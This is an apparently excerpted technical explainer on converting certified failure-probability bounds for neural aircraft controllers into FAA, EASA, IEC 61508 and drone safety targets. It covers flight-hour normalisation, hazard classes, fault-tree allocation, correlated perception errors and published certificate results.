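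The starting term is easier to satisfy on long flights. If the controller runs without a break for D hours at 36,000 steps an hour, the limit per flight hour is

(η + 36,000βD)/D = η/D + 36,000β

On a ten-hour flight, η could be as high as 10⁻⁸ if β were negligible. The limit on β does not depend on the flight's length. Splitting an hour into 360 windows would count η 360 times and require the system to return to the initial set between windows, so one long horizon is better when the certificate permits it.

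### A controller used once per flight

A landing controller does not work for hours on end. If the aircraft uses a controller n times per flight, each use fails with probability at most p, and the mean flight lasts D hours, then

average probability per flight hour ≤ np/D

For a controller used only once, to land, on a 2.5-hour flight, the target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour allows a p of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing. If the landing takes one minute, a controller that ran continuously would need a p of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per minute to meet the same target. The landing controller's requirement is 150 times looser because it runs for only one of the flight's 150 minutes.

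In the taxi example, the bound for a randomly chosen run was 0.0075. A flight includes one run before take-off and another after landing, so the bound is 0.015 per flight, or 0.006 per flight hour if the mean flight lasts 2.5 hours.

Aviation targets are set per flight hour, so we divide the bound by the length of the whole flight, not by the time the controller is switched on. Suppose a 2.5-hour flight ends with a one-minute landing that fails with probability at most 10⁻⁶. The bound is then 4 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Dividing by the one minute would give 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour of controller operation, which is not comparable with the targets.

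Supermartingale certificates with an unlimited horizon always need this episode-based conversion because they have no T to divide by. The upper bound of 1/ε on the mean number of steps is not a safe substitute for T, since actual runs may be far shorter and dividing by too long a time understates the rate.

### The four-step calculation

The FAA circular lays out the official conversion in four steps, which treat an aircraft's life as a sequence of average flights.

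1. Determine the average flight. Its duration is the expected total of flight hours over the aircraft's service life divided by the total number of flights. The applicant, meaning the company seeking approval, also estimates how long each phase lasts, and adds average taxi times where appropriate.
2. Calculate the probability of the failure condition on one such flight, from every combination of failures and events that contributes to it.
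3. Average that probability over the relevant series of flights, such as the life of the aircraft or the period after which the cycle of inspections repeats.
4. Divide by the average flight duration.

A certified bound enters at step 2. For example, a landing controller might contribute at most 4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight to the probability of a catastrophic runway departure, and brake faults another 10⁻⁹, for a total of at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* explains that the sum of the separate probabilities is an upper limit on the probability that at least one of the causes occurs, so adding them is safe even when causes overlap. If every flight is alike, step 3 changes nothing, and step 4 divides by a flight length of 2.5 hours to give 2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

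Step 3 matters when a fault can persist unnoticed from one flight to the next. Suppose the controller's camera gets knocked out of alignment with probability 10⁻⁶ per flight, and mechanics check it every 100 flights. The probability of misalignment rises from 10⁻⁶ on the first flight after a check to 10⁻⁴ on the hundredth, with an average of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. If a misaligned camera makes the controller fail one landing in a thousand, this adds 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, ten times the contribution of everything else. The total is 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. A certificate that assumes a correctly aligned camera would not include this increase.

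The circular's formula for this step is confusing. In MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, a critic who helped to write the latest version of an industry guide to safety assessment calls the published version incoherent. According to the text, applicants should add up the probabilities for all the flights and divide by the number of flights. For a part whose condition is unknown at take-off, however, the formula divides the probability for a single unspecified flight by the number of flights. If we take that to be the last flight before the check, the camera figure becomes 10⁻⁴/100, or 10⁻⁶, which is the probability that the camera goes out of alignment on a given flight. The risk depends on the average probability that the aircraft is flying with a misaligned camera, which is 50 times higher. The lower figure would give a total of 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, within the FAA's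 tolerance for a catastrophic condition, but the correct average gives a total well outside it. An assessor should follow the text and take the average.

Calculating the risk for a flight of mean length can also give the wrong average. The barrier bound η + βH is linear in the horizon H, so its average over long and short flights equals its value for a flight of mean length. But the probability of a condition that needs two independent failures on the same flight grows roughly with the square of the duration. If half the flights last 2 hours and half last 10, the mean is 6 hours. The average of the squares is 52 but the square of the mean is only 36, so a calculation for the mean flight comes out about 30 per cent too low. Where the difference is significant, the FAA asks for a better model of the flight of average risk.

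### Conditions confined to one phase of flight

Step 4 has an exception for failure conditions confined to certain flight phases. In paragraph 7.6 and Appendix F of its circular, the FAA tells applicants to express the probability of such a condition per flight and then divide by one hour, because the risk should not be "averaged out over a flight of mean duration". Suppose a neural controller lands an aircraft whose mean flight lasts ten hours, and the probability of a catastrophic failure is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing. Dividing by one hour gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is five times the limit and also beyond the tolerance, whereas dividing by ten hours would have given 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, half the limit.

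The European guidance has the same four steps without the one-hour rule. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24*, published in January 2020, tells applicants to account for the time at risk when an event matters only in certain phases of flight. Its separate guidance on flight controls notes that when a failure condition is tied to a flight condition that occurs once per flight, engineers typically express the failure rate per flight, per take-off or per landing.

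The same critic argues that the one-hour rule is a misunderstanding. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* starts from the original purpose of the target, which was to keep the probability of a catastrophic accident from a given system failure below 1 in 100 over ten million flight hours. Aircraft with a mean flight of D hours make 10⁷/D flights in that time. The probability per flight, P, must therefore satisfy

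(10⁷/D) × P < 10⁻², or P/D < 10⁻⁹

Nothing in this derivation depends on when during the flight the failure occurs. The table follows the critic's two example systems, one with a steady risk and one whose risk is confined to the first half hour, and adds the result of the FAA's rule:

| System | Mean flight | Probability per flight | Divided by mean duration | Divided by one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
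| 10⁻⁹ per hour throughout | 10 hours | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | Rule does not apply |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the first 30 minutes | 10 hours | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the first 30 minutes | 2 hours | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |

The first two systems cause the same number of accidents over ten million hours, but only the first passes under the FAA's rule. Dividing by the mean duration gives them the same rate. It also correctly gives different rates for the second and third rows, because aircraft on two-hour flights take off five times as often in the same number of hours.

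The choice of unit depends on which measure of risk should be held constant. MathPages takes it to be deaths per passenger-mile. Large airliners cruise at similar speeds, so miles are proportional to hours, and dividing by flight duration allows one threshold to apply to both short-haul and long-haul aircraft. On that view, the critic's arithmetic is right. But someone could reasonably want every landing to be equally safe, whether it follows one hour of cruise or twelve, and the FAA's rule does that by setting the limit at 10⁻⁹ per landing. The circular does not defend this choice further.

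The sentence that MathPages criticizes comes from the FAA's December 2022 draft. The FAA kept the rule in the final text of August 2024, despite several objections during the public consultation. According to MathPages, the 1982 and 1988 circulars each had a vaguely worded exception of this kind, which an expert group deleted from its own draft in 2002. EASA adopted that group's version, but the FAA did not.

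The final circular gives the method the FAA expects by default, although an applicant can propose another. Manufacturers often want approval in both the United States and Europe, and the FAA notes that they must generally meet both standards where the two differ. The safest course is to state the probability per landing and then convert it by both methods. For mean flights longer than an hour, a controller that meets 10⁻⁹ per landing satisfies either method. On shorter flights, the FAA's rule is more lenient. With half-hour flights, for example, 10⁻⁹ per landing is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour actually flown.

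### Targets per demand and per hour

Some industries avoid part of this difficulty by having two sets of targets. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in settings such as chemical plants and machinery, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. If a function has to act no more than once a year, the standard limits its probability of dangerous failure per demand, meaning each time it has to act. If the function acts more often, or continuously, the standard limits its dangerous failures per hour.

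| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so they express roughly the same accident frequency for a system with one demand a year. For anything used more often, the per-demand column allows accidents far too often.

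A certified bound per episode looks like a probability per demand, so it is easy to compare it with the wrong column of the SIL table. Suppose a landing controller has a certified failure probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ per landing. In the per-demand column, that falls in the range for SIL 4, the strictest level. But an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year in flights of 2.5 hours lands 1,200 times a year, which is too often for the per-demand column to apply. Per flight hour, the bound is 8 × 10⁻⁶, which falls in the range for SIL 1. Regulators do not use SILs to approve civil aircraft, but the same confusion can arise with any target that has no time in its units.

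A per-hour target suits a controller that steers continuously or acts on every flight, while a per-demand target suits one that acts only in a rare event, such as a neural controller that takes over the steering only when the crew rejects a take-off. The FAA accepts a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for rejected take-offs, so the aircraft in this example would have one about every five or six years. If the controller fails in at most one in 10,000 of these events, the combined probability is at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. That is 6 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour using the mean flight duration, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ using the one-hour rule.

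Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the certificate covers the conditions in which rejected take-offs happen. Crews reject take-offs because of engine failures and burst tyres, among other things, and an aircraft with a burst tyre is harder to steer. A bound proved for an undamaged aircraft would be a poor guide to how the controller performs when the crew needs it.

Aviation also has a few per-demand targets. For a jammed flight control surface, EASA assumes that the jam has already happened and requires that the combined probability of further failures that could prevent a safe landing be 1 in 1,000 or less. If a neural controller had to fly and land the jammed aircraft, an assessor could compare its failure probability for that episode with the 1 in 1,000 limit without converting it to a rate per flight hour.

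## Matching the unsafe set to a hazard and its target

An assessor can compare a rate per flight hour with a target only after deciding how much harm the failure does. Engineers decide this in a functional hazard assessment, which they prepare early in a project and update as the design develops. They list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, work out how each function could fail, and give every resulting failure condition a severity class. In its guidance for large aircraft, the FAA notes that the failure conditions at the level of the whole aircraft do not depend on how the designers carry out a function. Steering on the ground can therefore fail in the same ways whether a conventional computer or a neural controller does it:

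- The aircraft cannot steer, and the crew knows.
- The aircraft cannot steer, and the crew does not know.
- The aircraft turns when it should go straight.
- The aircraft turns too little or too late.

Losing the steering without a warning is usually worse than losing it with one, because the crew starts braking later. Assessors classify a condition by its most severe effect on the aircraft, the crew, the passengers or people outside. They also allow for circumstances that make the condition worse, such as a strong crosswind, or milder, such as a second system that still does the same job.

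Assessors can also take crew action into account, but the credit is all or nothing, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of a crew error. They may assume that the crew acts correctly only if the warning is clear and the required action is manageable. They therefore cannot divide a controller's failure rate by ten on the grounds that pilots catch nine errors out of ten.

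### Why a set of positions is not yet a failure condition

An unsafe set such as "more than 10 metres off the centreline" specifies only the aircraft's position. An aircraft can be there at walking pace with the crew already braking, or at 70 knots with nobody aware of a problem, and these two cases belong in different severity classes.

The same gap appears when engineers measure a network's errors directly. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes counting how often a network's error exceeds a safety threshold. This count estimates the probability of failure only if exceeding the threshold results in a failure, which Dalla Corte lists as an assumption of the method. Engineers who use an unsafe set likewise need to justify the assumption that reaching it results in a failure.

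The aviation authorities of Brazil, Canada, Europe and the United States have agreed on when a runway excursion begins. Under the practice in *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024), issued by CATA, their joint group for large aircraft, it begins when any landing gear first leaves the runway or taxiway. In the taxi example, the position p is the middle of the aircraft. If the main wheels are 3 metres either side of it, the outer wheel crosses the edge at 10 metres when p reaches 7 metres, so the unsafe set should begin there. A run in which p reaches 8 metres and then returns is an excursion, but it falls outside the certificate's unsafe set, which begins at 10 metres. The certified figure is therefore not an upper bound on the probability of an excursion.

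The minimum severity class then depends on speed. The last column adds the limits for large aircraft:

| Speed when the gear leaves the pavement | Minimum class | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 knots | Major | 10⁻⁵ |
| Above 30 and up to 60 knots | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| Above 60 knots | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |

At 5 metres per second, or about 10 knots, the taxiing aircraft falls in the first row. CATA warns applicants not to treat the speeds as sharp boundaries, and says the speed may not matter if the failure makes the aircraft accelerate. Under an earlier, stricter FAA policy, an uncontrolled excursion was catastrophic from about 30 knots and hazardous below that, unless the applicant could justify another class. The limit for a 20-knot excursion can therefore be 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁵, depending on which guidance the applicant and the authority have agreed to use.

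### Nested unsafe sets

A single trajectory can pass through several severity classes during a landing roll. Let U₁ be the set of states with a wheel off the pavement, U₂ the states in U₁ where the aircraft is moving faster than 30 knots, and U₃ the states in U₁ where it is moving faster than 60 knots. Each set contains the next, so any trajectory that enters U₃ also enters U₁.

A bound for U₁ is therefore also valid for U₃, but it is far too loose. If a certificate limits entry into U₁ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, the controller meets the major limit. But we know only that the rate for U₃ is also at most 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is 4,000 times the catastrophic limit. Each set needs its own bound, and speed has to be a state variable. The taxi model holds speed constant, so it can't represent the faster cases.

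One supermartingale certificate can supply all three bounds, because its danger level V reaches any level λ with probability at most 1/λ. An analyst could require V to be at least 10³ on U₁, 10⁵ on U₂ and 10⁷ on U₃, which would give limits of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ per run. But V must then fall on average from every state where it is below 10⁷, including states where a wheel is already off the pavement. The model therefore has to describe how the aircraft moves on grass, where grip and drag are different.

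### When to multiply by a probability of harm

The speed-based classes already allow for the fact that most excursions hurt nobody, so multiplying the bound by the fraction that hurt someone would count the same allowance twice. An aircraft that leaves the pavement at 20 knots seldom kills anyone, which is why its limit can be 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁹. CATA also lets applicants assume a properly designed and maintained airport, and leave buildings, vehicles and other aircraft beside the runway out of the analysis, so the chance of hitting nothing is already included.

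Multiplying is legitimate when the failure condition requires a further event of known frequency, such as the rejected take-offs earlier or a strong crosswind. The FAA accepts a probability of 10⁻² per flight for a crosswind above 20 knots during take-off and landing. Suppose a controller lets the aircraft leave the runway at high speed only in such winds, and a certificate for those winds limits failure to 10⁻⁵ per landing. The combined limit is then 10⁻⁷ per flight. A bound averaged over all weather should not be multiplied by 10⁻², because it already includes the rarity of strong winds.

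Applicants get no such credit for ordinary conditions. CATA requires them to assume a crosswind of at least 10 knots with probability 1. The FAA also generally does not accept a single failure that becomes catastrophic in combination with an operational or environmental condition, however low their combined probability.

The second factor must also be the probability of the further event given the failure. An aircraft might spend only 2 per cent of its ground time above 60 knots, but if steering is harder at high speed, 30 per cent of its excursions might happen above that speed. Using 2 per cent as the second factor would then understate the catastrophic rate by a factor of 15.

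### Dividing the target with a fault tree

Designers divide the limit for a failure condition among its possible causes, usually with a fault tree, a diagram with the failure condition at the top and the events that could produce it below. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and the probability of the result is at most the sum of their probabilities. An AND gate joins events that must all happen. If they are independent, the probability of the result is the product of their probabilities. In an example from the FAA, one fault is present but hidden with probability 1 in 1,000 and a second occurs at 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, so together they cause the failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

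For a low-speed excursion of a large aircraft, with its major limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, a tree with one OR gate might give these shares:

| Cause | Share per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Steering actuator and linkage | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Brakes | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Camera and computer hardware | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Errors of the neural controller | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

With a mean flight of 2.5 hours and two taxi runs per flight, the controller's share of the limit is 3.75 × 10⁻⁶ per run. The earlier taxi certificate gave 0.0075 per run, which is 2,000 times too high. Compared with the whole limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, it would have appeared only 600 times too high.

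The designers choose how to divide the allowance among the causes, and they can move some of it from one cause to another as long as the total stays within the limit. More reliable brakes, for example, would let them give a neural controller a larger share.

### From a hazard to a single image

The last row of that table departs from normal practice in aviation, where quantitative fault trees cover hardware failures. Engineers control software errors through a rigorous development process and don't assign them probabilities. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that the fault tree should include a probability of error for a neural network. A fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, but images occur with certain frequencies, so its wrong answers do too.

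Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, applies this to an aircraft emergency braking system. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a network detects the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. It can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out. Because the pilot is still the main protection and the alert is an extra layer, the hazard assessment classes a malfunction of the alert as minor. If the aircraft relied on the network alone, the failure condition would be entering a restricted area, which could be classed as much more severe.

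The allocation starts from figures in an earlier safety assessment of the same system:

1. The limit for a minor condition is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. The fault tree gives failures to detect a sign 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. For a mean flight of four hours, this is 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, or a tenth of the whole limit.
3. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so the limit for each is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai calls this the limit per taxi operation.

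The network gets more than one chance at each sign. The system collects its answers for 12 images and confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection, in any order. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image is missed with probability m, independently of the others, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

Pr[sign not confirmed] = Σ C(12, i) mⁱ (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7, 8, …, 12

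Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are the missed ones. For m = 0.1, the main terms are

- 7 misses: 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.68 × 10⁻⁵
- 8 misses: 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ = 0.32 × 10⁻⁵
- 9 or more misses: about 0.02 × 10⁻⁵

The total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. It reaches the limit of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ at m = 0.124, the highest acceptable miss rate. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

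The tolerable miss rate depends strongly on the voting rule. It would rise to about 0.17 if five detections were enough to confirm a sign, and fall to about 0.08 if the system needed seven. Requiring fewer detections also makes false alarms more likely. Pai does not yet model false alarms, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

To check the miss rate by testing, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to stray from the true value. For the measured and true rates to differ by more than ε with probability at most δ, it is enough to have

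N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent test images. Pai takes δ = 0.001 and sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. This gives ln(2000)/(2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 images after rounding up. The images must also be representative of service. Since successive frames from one approach to a sign resemble each other, a cautious tester would take only one image from each approach, and would need 26,393 approaches.

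### Are the image errors independent?

In this calculation, a network that misses one image in eight gives a system that misses one sign in 5,000. If the limit per sign were a hundred times lower, at 2 × 10⁻⁶, the tolerable miss rate per image would only halve, to about 0.06. Both results depend on the misses being independent.

Failures to detect the sign in successive images are unlikely to be independent. The design assumes a taxi speed of up to 30 knots, a detection distance of at most 85 metres, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. The aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the network to find the sign. Glare or a dirty lens that hides the sign in the first image will probably still hide it in the twelfth.

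At the other extreme, the network misses a sign in either all 12 images or none. The miss rate per image is still 0.1, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. The table includes two intermediate cases, in which the miss rate varies from approach to approach, following a beta distribution (a standard model for an uncertain probability) with a mean of 0.1.

| Correlation between misses in two images of the same approach | Probability of not confirming the sign | Multiple of the limit |
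|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of 0.01 uses nearly all of the margin, and a correlation of 0.1 puts the system far over the limit. A test that measures only the average miss rate cannot distinguish these cases, because the average is the same in every row.

Pai concedes that the images form a correlated series and violate the independence condition, but defends the calculation on two grounds. First, the requirements meet the allocated limit because Pai derived them from it mathematically. Second, Pai uses the binomial model only to set the requirements, not to verify them. Engineers must test the finished system on realistic, correlated data.

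The first argument holds only under the binomial model. A real network can meet the requirement of 0.1 per image and still exceed the limit per sign by a factor of 41 or 500. The second argument is better, because Pai's list of requirements also includes the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. A tester who runs whole approaches and counts unconfirmed signs measures that probability directly, including the effect of any correlation. The requirement per image is a useful design goal, but meeting it is not evidence that the system meets its limit.

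The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. It also describes a common mode analysis that checks the events under each AND gate for shared causes. An applicant would find it hard to show that errors on twelve images are independent when the images come from one camera and are read by one network within about a second. A closed-loop certificate has the same weakness if its model samples perception errors independently at each step.

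### Targets for smaller aircraft and drones

The limit for a catastrophic condition is not 10⁻⁹ for every aircraft. For small aeroplanes, the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) sets out four classes, with these limits per flight hour:

| Class | Typical aircraft | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| II | Several piston engines, or any turbine engines, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
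| III | Piston or turbine engines, above 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| IV | Commuter aircraft | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

The limit for minor conditions is 10⁻³ in every class. The Grand Caravan from the taxi study has one turbine engine and weighs more than 6,000 pounds, so it belongs in Class III.

The FAA derived the Class I figure the same way as the airliner figure, but from a worse accident record. Single-engine aircraft under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility. About 10 per cent of accidents came from the aircraft's systems, which gives a rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for those accidents. The FAA then assumed ten potentially catastrophic conditions per aircraft, which gives 10⁻⁶ for each. British regulators had assumed a hundred for airliners. Heavier aircraft have fewer fatal accidents, so their limits are stricter.

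These figures date from 2011. In 2017 the FAA replaced its detailed rules for small aeroplanes with broader ones that applicants can meet by following industry standards. One of these standards, published by the standards body ASTM, covers system safety assessment and keeps the principle that a condition's severity can depend on the flight phase and the weather. Applicants should confirm with the FAA which numerical limits apply to a new project.

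Drone regulators often base safety requirements on the operation being flown. Many use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. SORA assigns each operation a level from I to VI, according to the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft. The levels correspond roughly to limits on how often the operator may lose control of the operation, from once in ten flight hours at level I to once in a million at level VI. Flying the same drone over a city instead of farmland can raise the level, which means the controller must be more reliable.

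A certified bound of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour would therefore be useful for some aircraft, even though it is a thousand times too high for a catastrophic condition on an airliner. If the whole limit were allocated to the controller, the bound would be low enough for any major condition in the table and for hazardous conditions in Classes I and II. It would exactly meet the limit for a catastrophic condition in Class I and the strictest SORA level. If the controller's share in the fault tree is only a tenth of the limit, as in Pai's example, the full limit must be at least 10⁻⁵ for the bound to be low enough. That still includes major conditions on every class of aeroplane, hazardous conditions in Class I, and drone operations up to SORA level V.

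## What published certificates achieve

Published certificates for neural controllers give upper bounds on the probability of failure per run, ranging from one in ten to one in a million. They concern small mathematical models used as test problems. The most common is the inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller has to balance upright with limited torque. In the collision-avoidance problem, a point has to reach a target without hitting either of two obstacles. A linear system multiplies its state by a fixed matrix at each step, then adds the control input and some noise. The triple integrator is a linear system with three variables. The Lorenz system is a standard example of chaos. Geometric Brownian motion is a random process, also used in finance, in which the noise grows with the state. The XV-15, a NASA tilt-rotor that has to pass from near-hover to forward flight, is the only aircraft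 in the table.

| Source | System | State variables | Time step | Noise | Certified probability | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues | Linear system; pendulum; collision avoidance | 2 | Discrete | Added at each step | 0.933; 0.921; 0.904 | Limit of 3 hours |
| Neustroev and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Continuous | Brownian | 0.9 to reach the goal, 0.9 to stay | About 50 seconds of checking |
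| Neustroev and colleagues | Geometric Brownian motion, no neural controller | 2 | Continuous | Brownian | 0.9 to reach the goal, 0.9 to stay | About 4 minutes of checking |
| Badings and colleagues | Linear system, two layouts; collision avoidance | 2 | Discrete | Bounded | 0.999999 | 42 to 175 seconds |
| Badings and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 0.05 | Bounded | 0.999999 | 137 seconds |
| Badings and colleagues | Triple integrator | 3 | Discrete | Bounded | 0.999999 | 454 seconds |
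| Badings and colleagues | Robot moving in a plane | 3 | 0.2 | Bounded | 0.9999 | 400 seconds |
| Badings and colleagues | Drone | 4 | 0.5 | Bounded | 0.9999, in half the attempts | Up to 90 minutes |
| *Training with Hard Constraints* | Lorenz system | 3 | Continuous | Brownian | 0.95 | 3.9 hours |
| *Training with Hard Constraints* | XV-15 tilt-rotor | 3 | Continuous | Brownian | 0.95 | 23 hours |
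| *Training with Hard Constraints* | Geometric Brownian motion, no neural controller | 5 | Continuous | Brownian | 0.95 | 32 hours |

Every row has an unlimited time horizon. The numerical time steps come from the models' equations, which give no units. The computing times were measured on different machines, ranging from a laptop to a workstation with a fast graphics card, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

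Žikelić and colleagues published the first results of this kind in 2022. They raised the required probability until their algorithm could no longer find a certificate, and reported the highest value for which it had succeeded. For comparison, they also rescaled an older type of certificate, which proves only that the system eventually reaches its target, to get a limit on failure. The rescaled certificate gave 0.834 for the linear system and 0.479 for the pendulum, and failed on collision avoidance.

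The algorithm can retrain the controller while it looks for a certificate. A second experiment started from poorly trained controllers. With the controllers fixed, the algorithm found no certificate for any of the three systems. When it could also adjust the controllers, it certified 0.967 for the linear system and 0.809 for collision avoidance, but it still failed on the pendulum. An assessor should therefore check that the network on the aircraft is the one the certification process produced, rather than the original.

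### The steepness problem

A limit of 7 to 10 per cent on failure is a long way from any aviation target, and the shape of the certificate explains why progress beyond it was slow. An ordinary supermartingale certificate V has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − ρ) between the initial set and the unsafe set. If these are a distance D apart, then somewhere between them its slope must be at least

(1/(1 − ρ) − 1)/D

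A function's Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate at which the function changes. In the pendulum problem of Badings and colleagues, D is 0.3, which gives the minimum slopes in the third column below. The last two columns are for the logarithm of V.

| Required probability ρ | Rise in V | Minimum slope of V | Rise in ln V | Minimum slope of ln V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 13 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
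| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 33,000 | 9.2 | 31 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 | 3.3 million | 13.8 | 46 |
| 0.999999999 | About a billion | 3.3 billion | 20.7 | 69 |

A steep certificate needs a fine grid because the verifier requires an extra margin of τK at each grid point, where τ is the grid spacing and K is proportional to the certificate's steepest slope.

In an example from Badings and colleagues, V is 148 at one grid point, and with ρ = 0.9999 and a spacing of 0.001, the ordinary margin is 200. The check therefore requires the expected value of V after one step to be below −52, which is impossible because V is never negative. The check becomes workable only at a spacing of about 0.000015. At that spacing, a uniform grid over the pendulum's states, a square 1.4 units wide, would have about 9 billion cells instead of 2 million.

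### Logarithmic certificates

Badings and colleagues train a network to represent W = ln V instead of V. W is at most 0 on the initial set and at least ln(1/(1 − ρ)) on the unsafe set, so for ρ = 0.999999 it has to rise by only 13.8. Their condition at each grid point x, with x′ as the next state, is

ln E[exp(W(x′))] < W(x) − τK

where K now depends on the slope of W. In terms of the original danger level, this is the same as E[V(x′)] < V(x)·exp(−τK). The margin has become a proportion of V rather than a fixed amount. This is enough because W changes by at most τK between the grid point and any state it covers, so V changes by at most a factor of exp(τK). In the example above, τK is 0.02. The expected value of V only has to fall by 2 per cent, from 148 to 145.5, and the original spacing of 0.001 is fine enough.

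The verifier also needs an upper limit on how steep its networks are, because calculating the exact figure for a neural network is intractable. A loose limit requires more grid points than necessary. The usual method multiplies the largest slopes of the separate layers, as if the worst case occurred in every layer at once. Badings and colleagues weight each neuron by how much it can affect the output, and they also use the shape of the ReLU, a common neuron function that passes positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a small network in their paper, the usual method gives a limit of 10, the weighting alone gives 6, and the two ideas together give 4, which is the true value.

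### The experiments

Badings and colleagues ran four versions of their program on the four two-dimensional problems to see which improvement mattered. Each version had ten attempts, each with a different random seed and a 30-minute limit. They counted a probability as verified if at least eight attempts succeeded. The table gives the highest verified probability and the average time it took.

| Problem | Both improvements | Logarithm only | Better slope limits only | Neither |
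|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.999999 (42 s) | 0.999999 (51 s) | 0.9999 (545 s) | 0.999 (699 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | 0.999999 (175 s) | 0.99 (668 s) | None | None |
| Pendulum | 0.999999 (137 s) | 0.999999 (218 s) | 0.9 (191 s) | 0.8 (721 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 0.999999 (137 s) | 0.999999 (227 s) | 0.99 (391 s) | 0.8 (252 s) |

The logarithm accounts for most of the gain, although the harder layout needed both improvements. Time depends much less on the required probability than before. With both improvements, the pendulum took 77 seconds at a required probability of 0.8 and 137 seconds at 0.999999, where the allowed failure probability is 200,000 times lower.

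Results are less consistent for systems with more state variables. The triple integrator reached 0.999999, but the planar robot reached 0.9999 and failed at 0.999999. The drone, which has four variables, reached 0.9999 in only five of ten attempts.

The program also needs tuning. When Badings and colleagues started from controllers trained by four other learning algorithms, one group of settings worked on most problems but often failed on the pendulum. A second group worked for every pendulum controller but failed on some of the others.

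### From one in a million to one in a billion

The highest probability in these experiments was 0.999999. For one failure in a billion, W would have to rise by 20.7 instead of 13.8, which is only half as much again. A simplified taxiing aircraft shows what that asks of the controller. The aircraft starts within 2 metres of the centreline and fails at 10 metres. At each step the controller moves it back towards the centre by m metres, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 metres disturbs it. If W rises by s per metre, the expected value of exp(W) changes at each step by a factor of

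exp(−sm + s²σ²/2)

This factor is below 1 when m is greater than sσ²/2. W must have a slope of about 2.6 to rise by 20.7 over 8 metres, so the controller has to move the aircraft back by at least 1.3 centimetres per step. A limit of one failure in a million requires only 0.9 centimetres, so in this model, moving the aircraft back about 50 per cent further per step allows a failure limit a thousand times lower.

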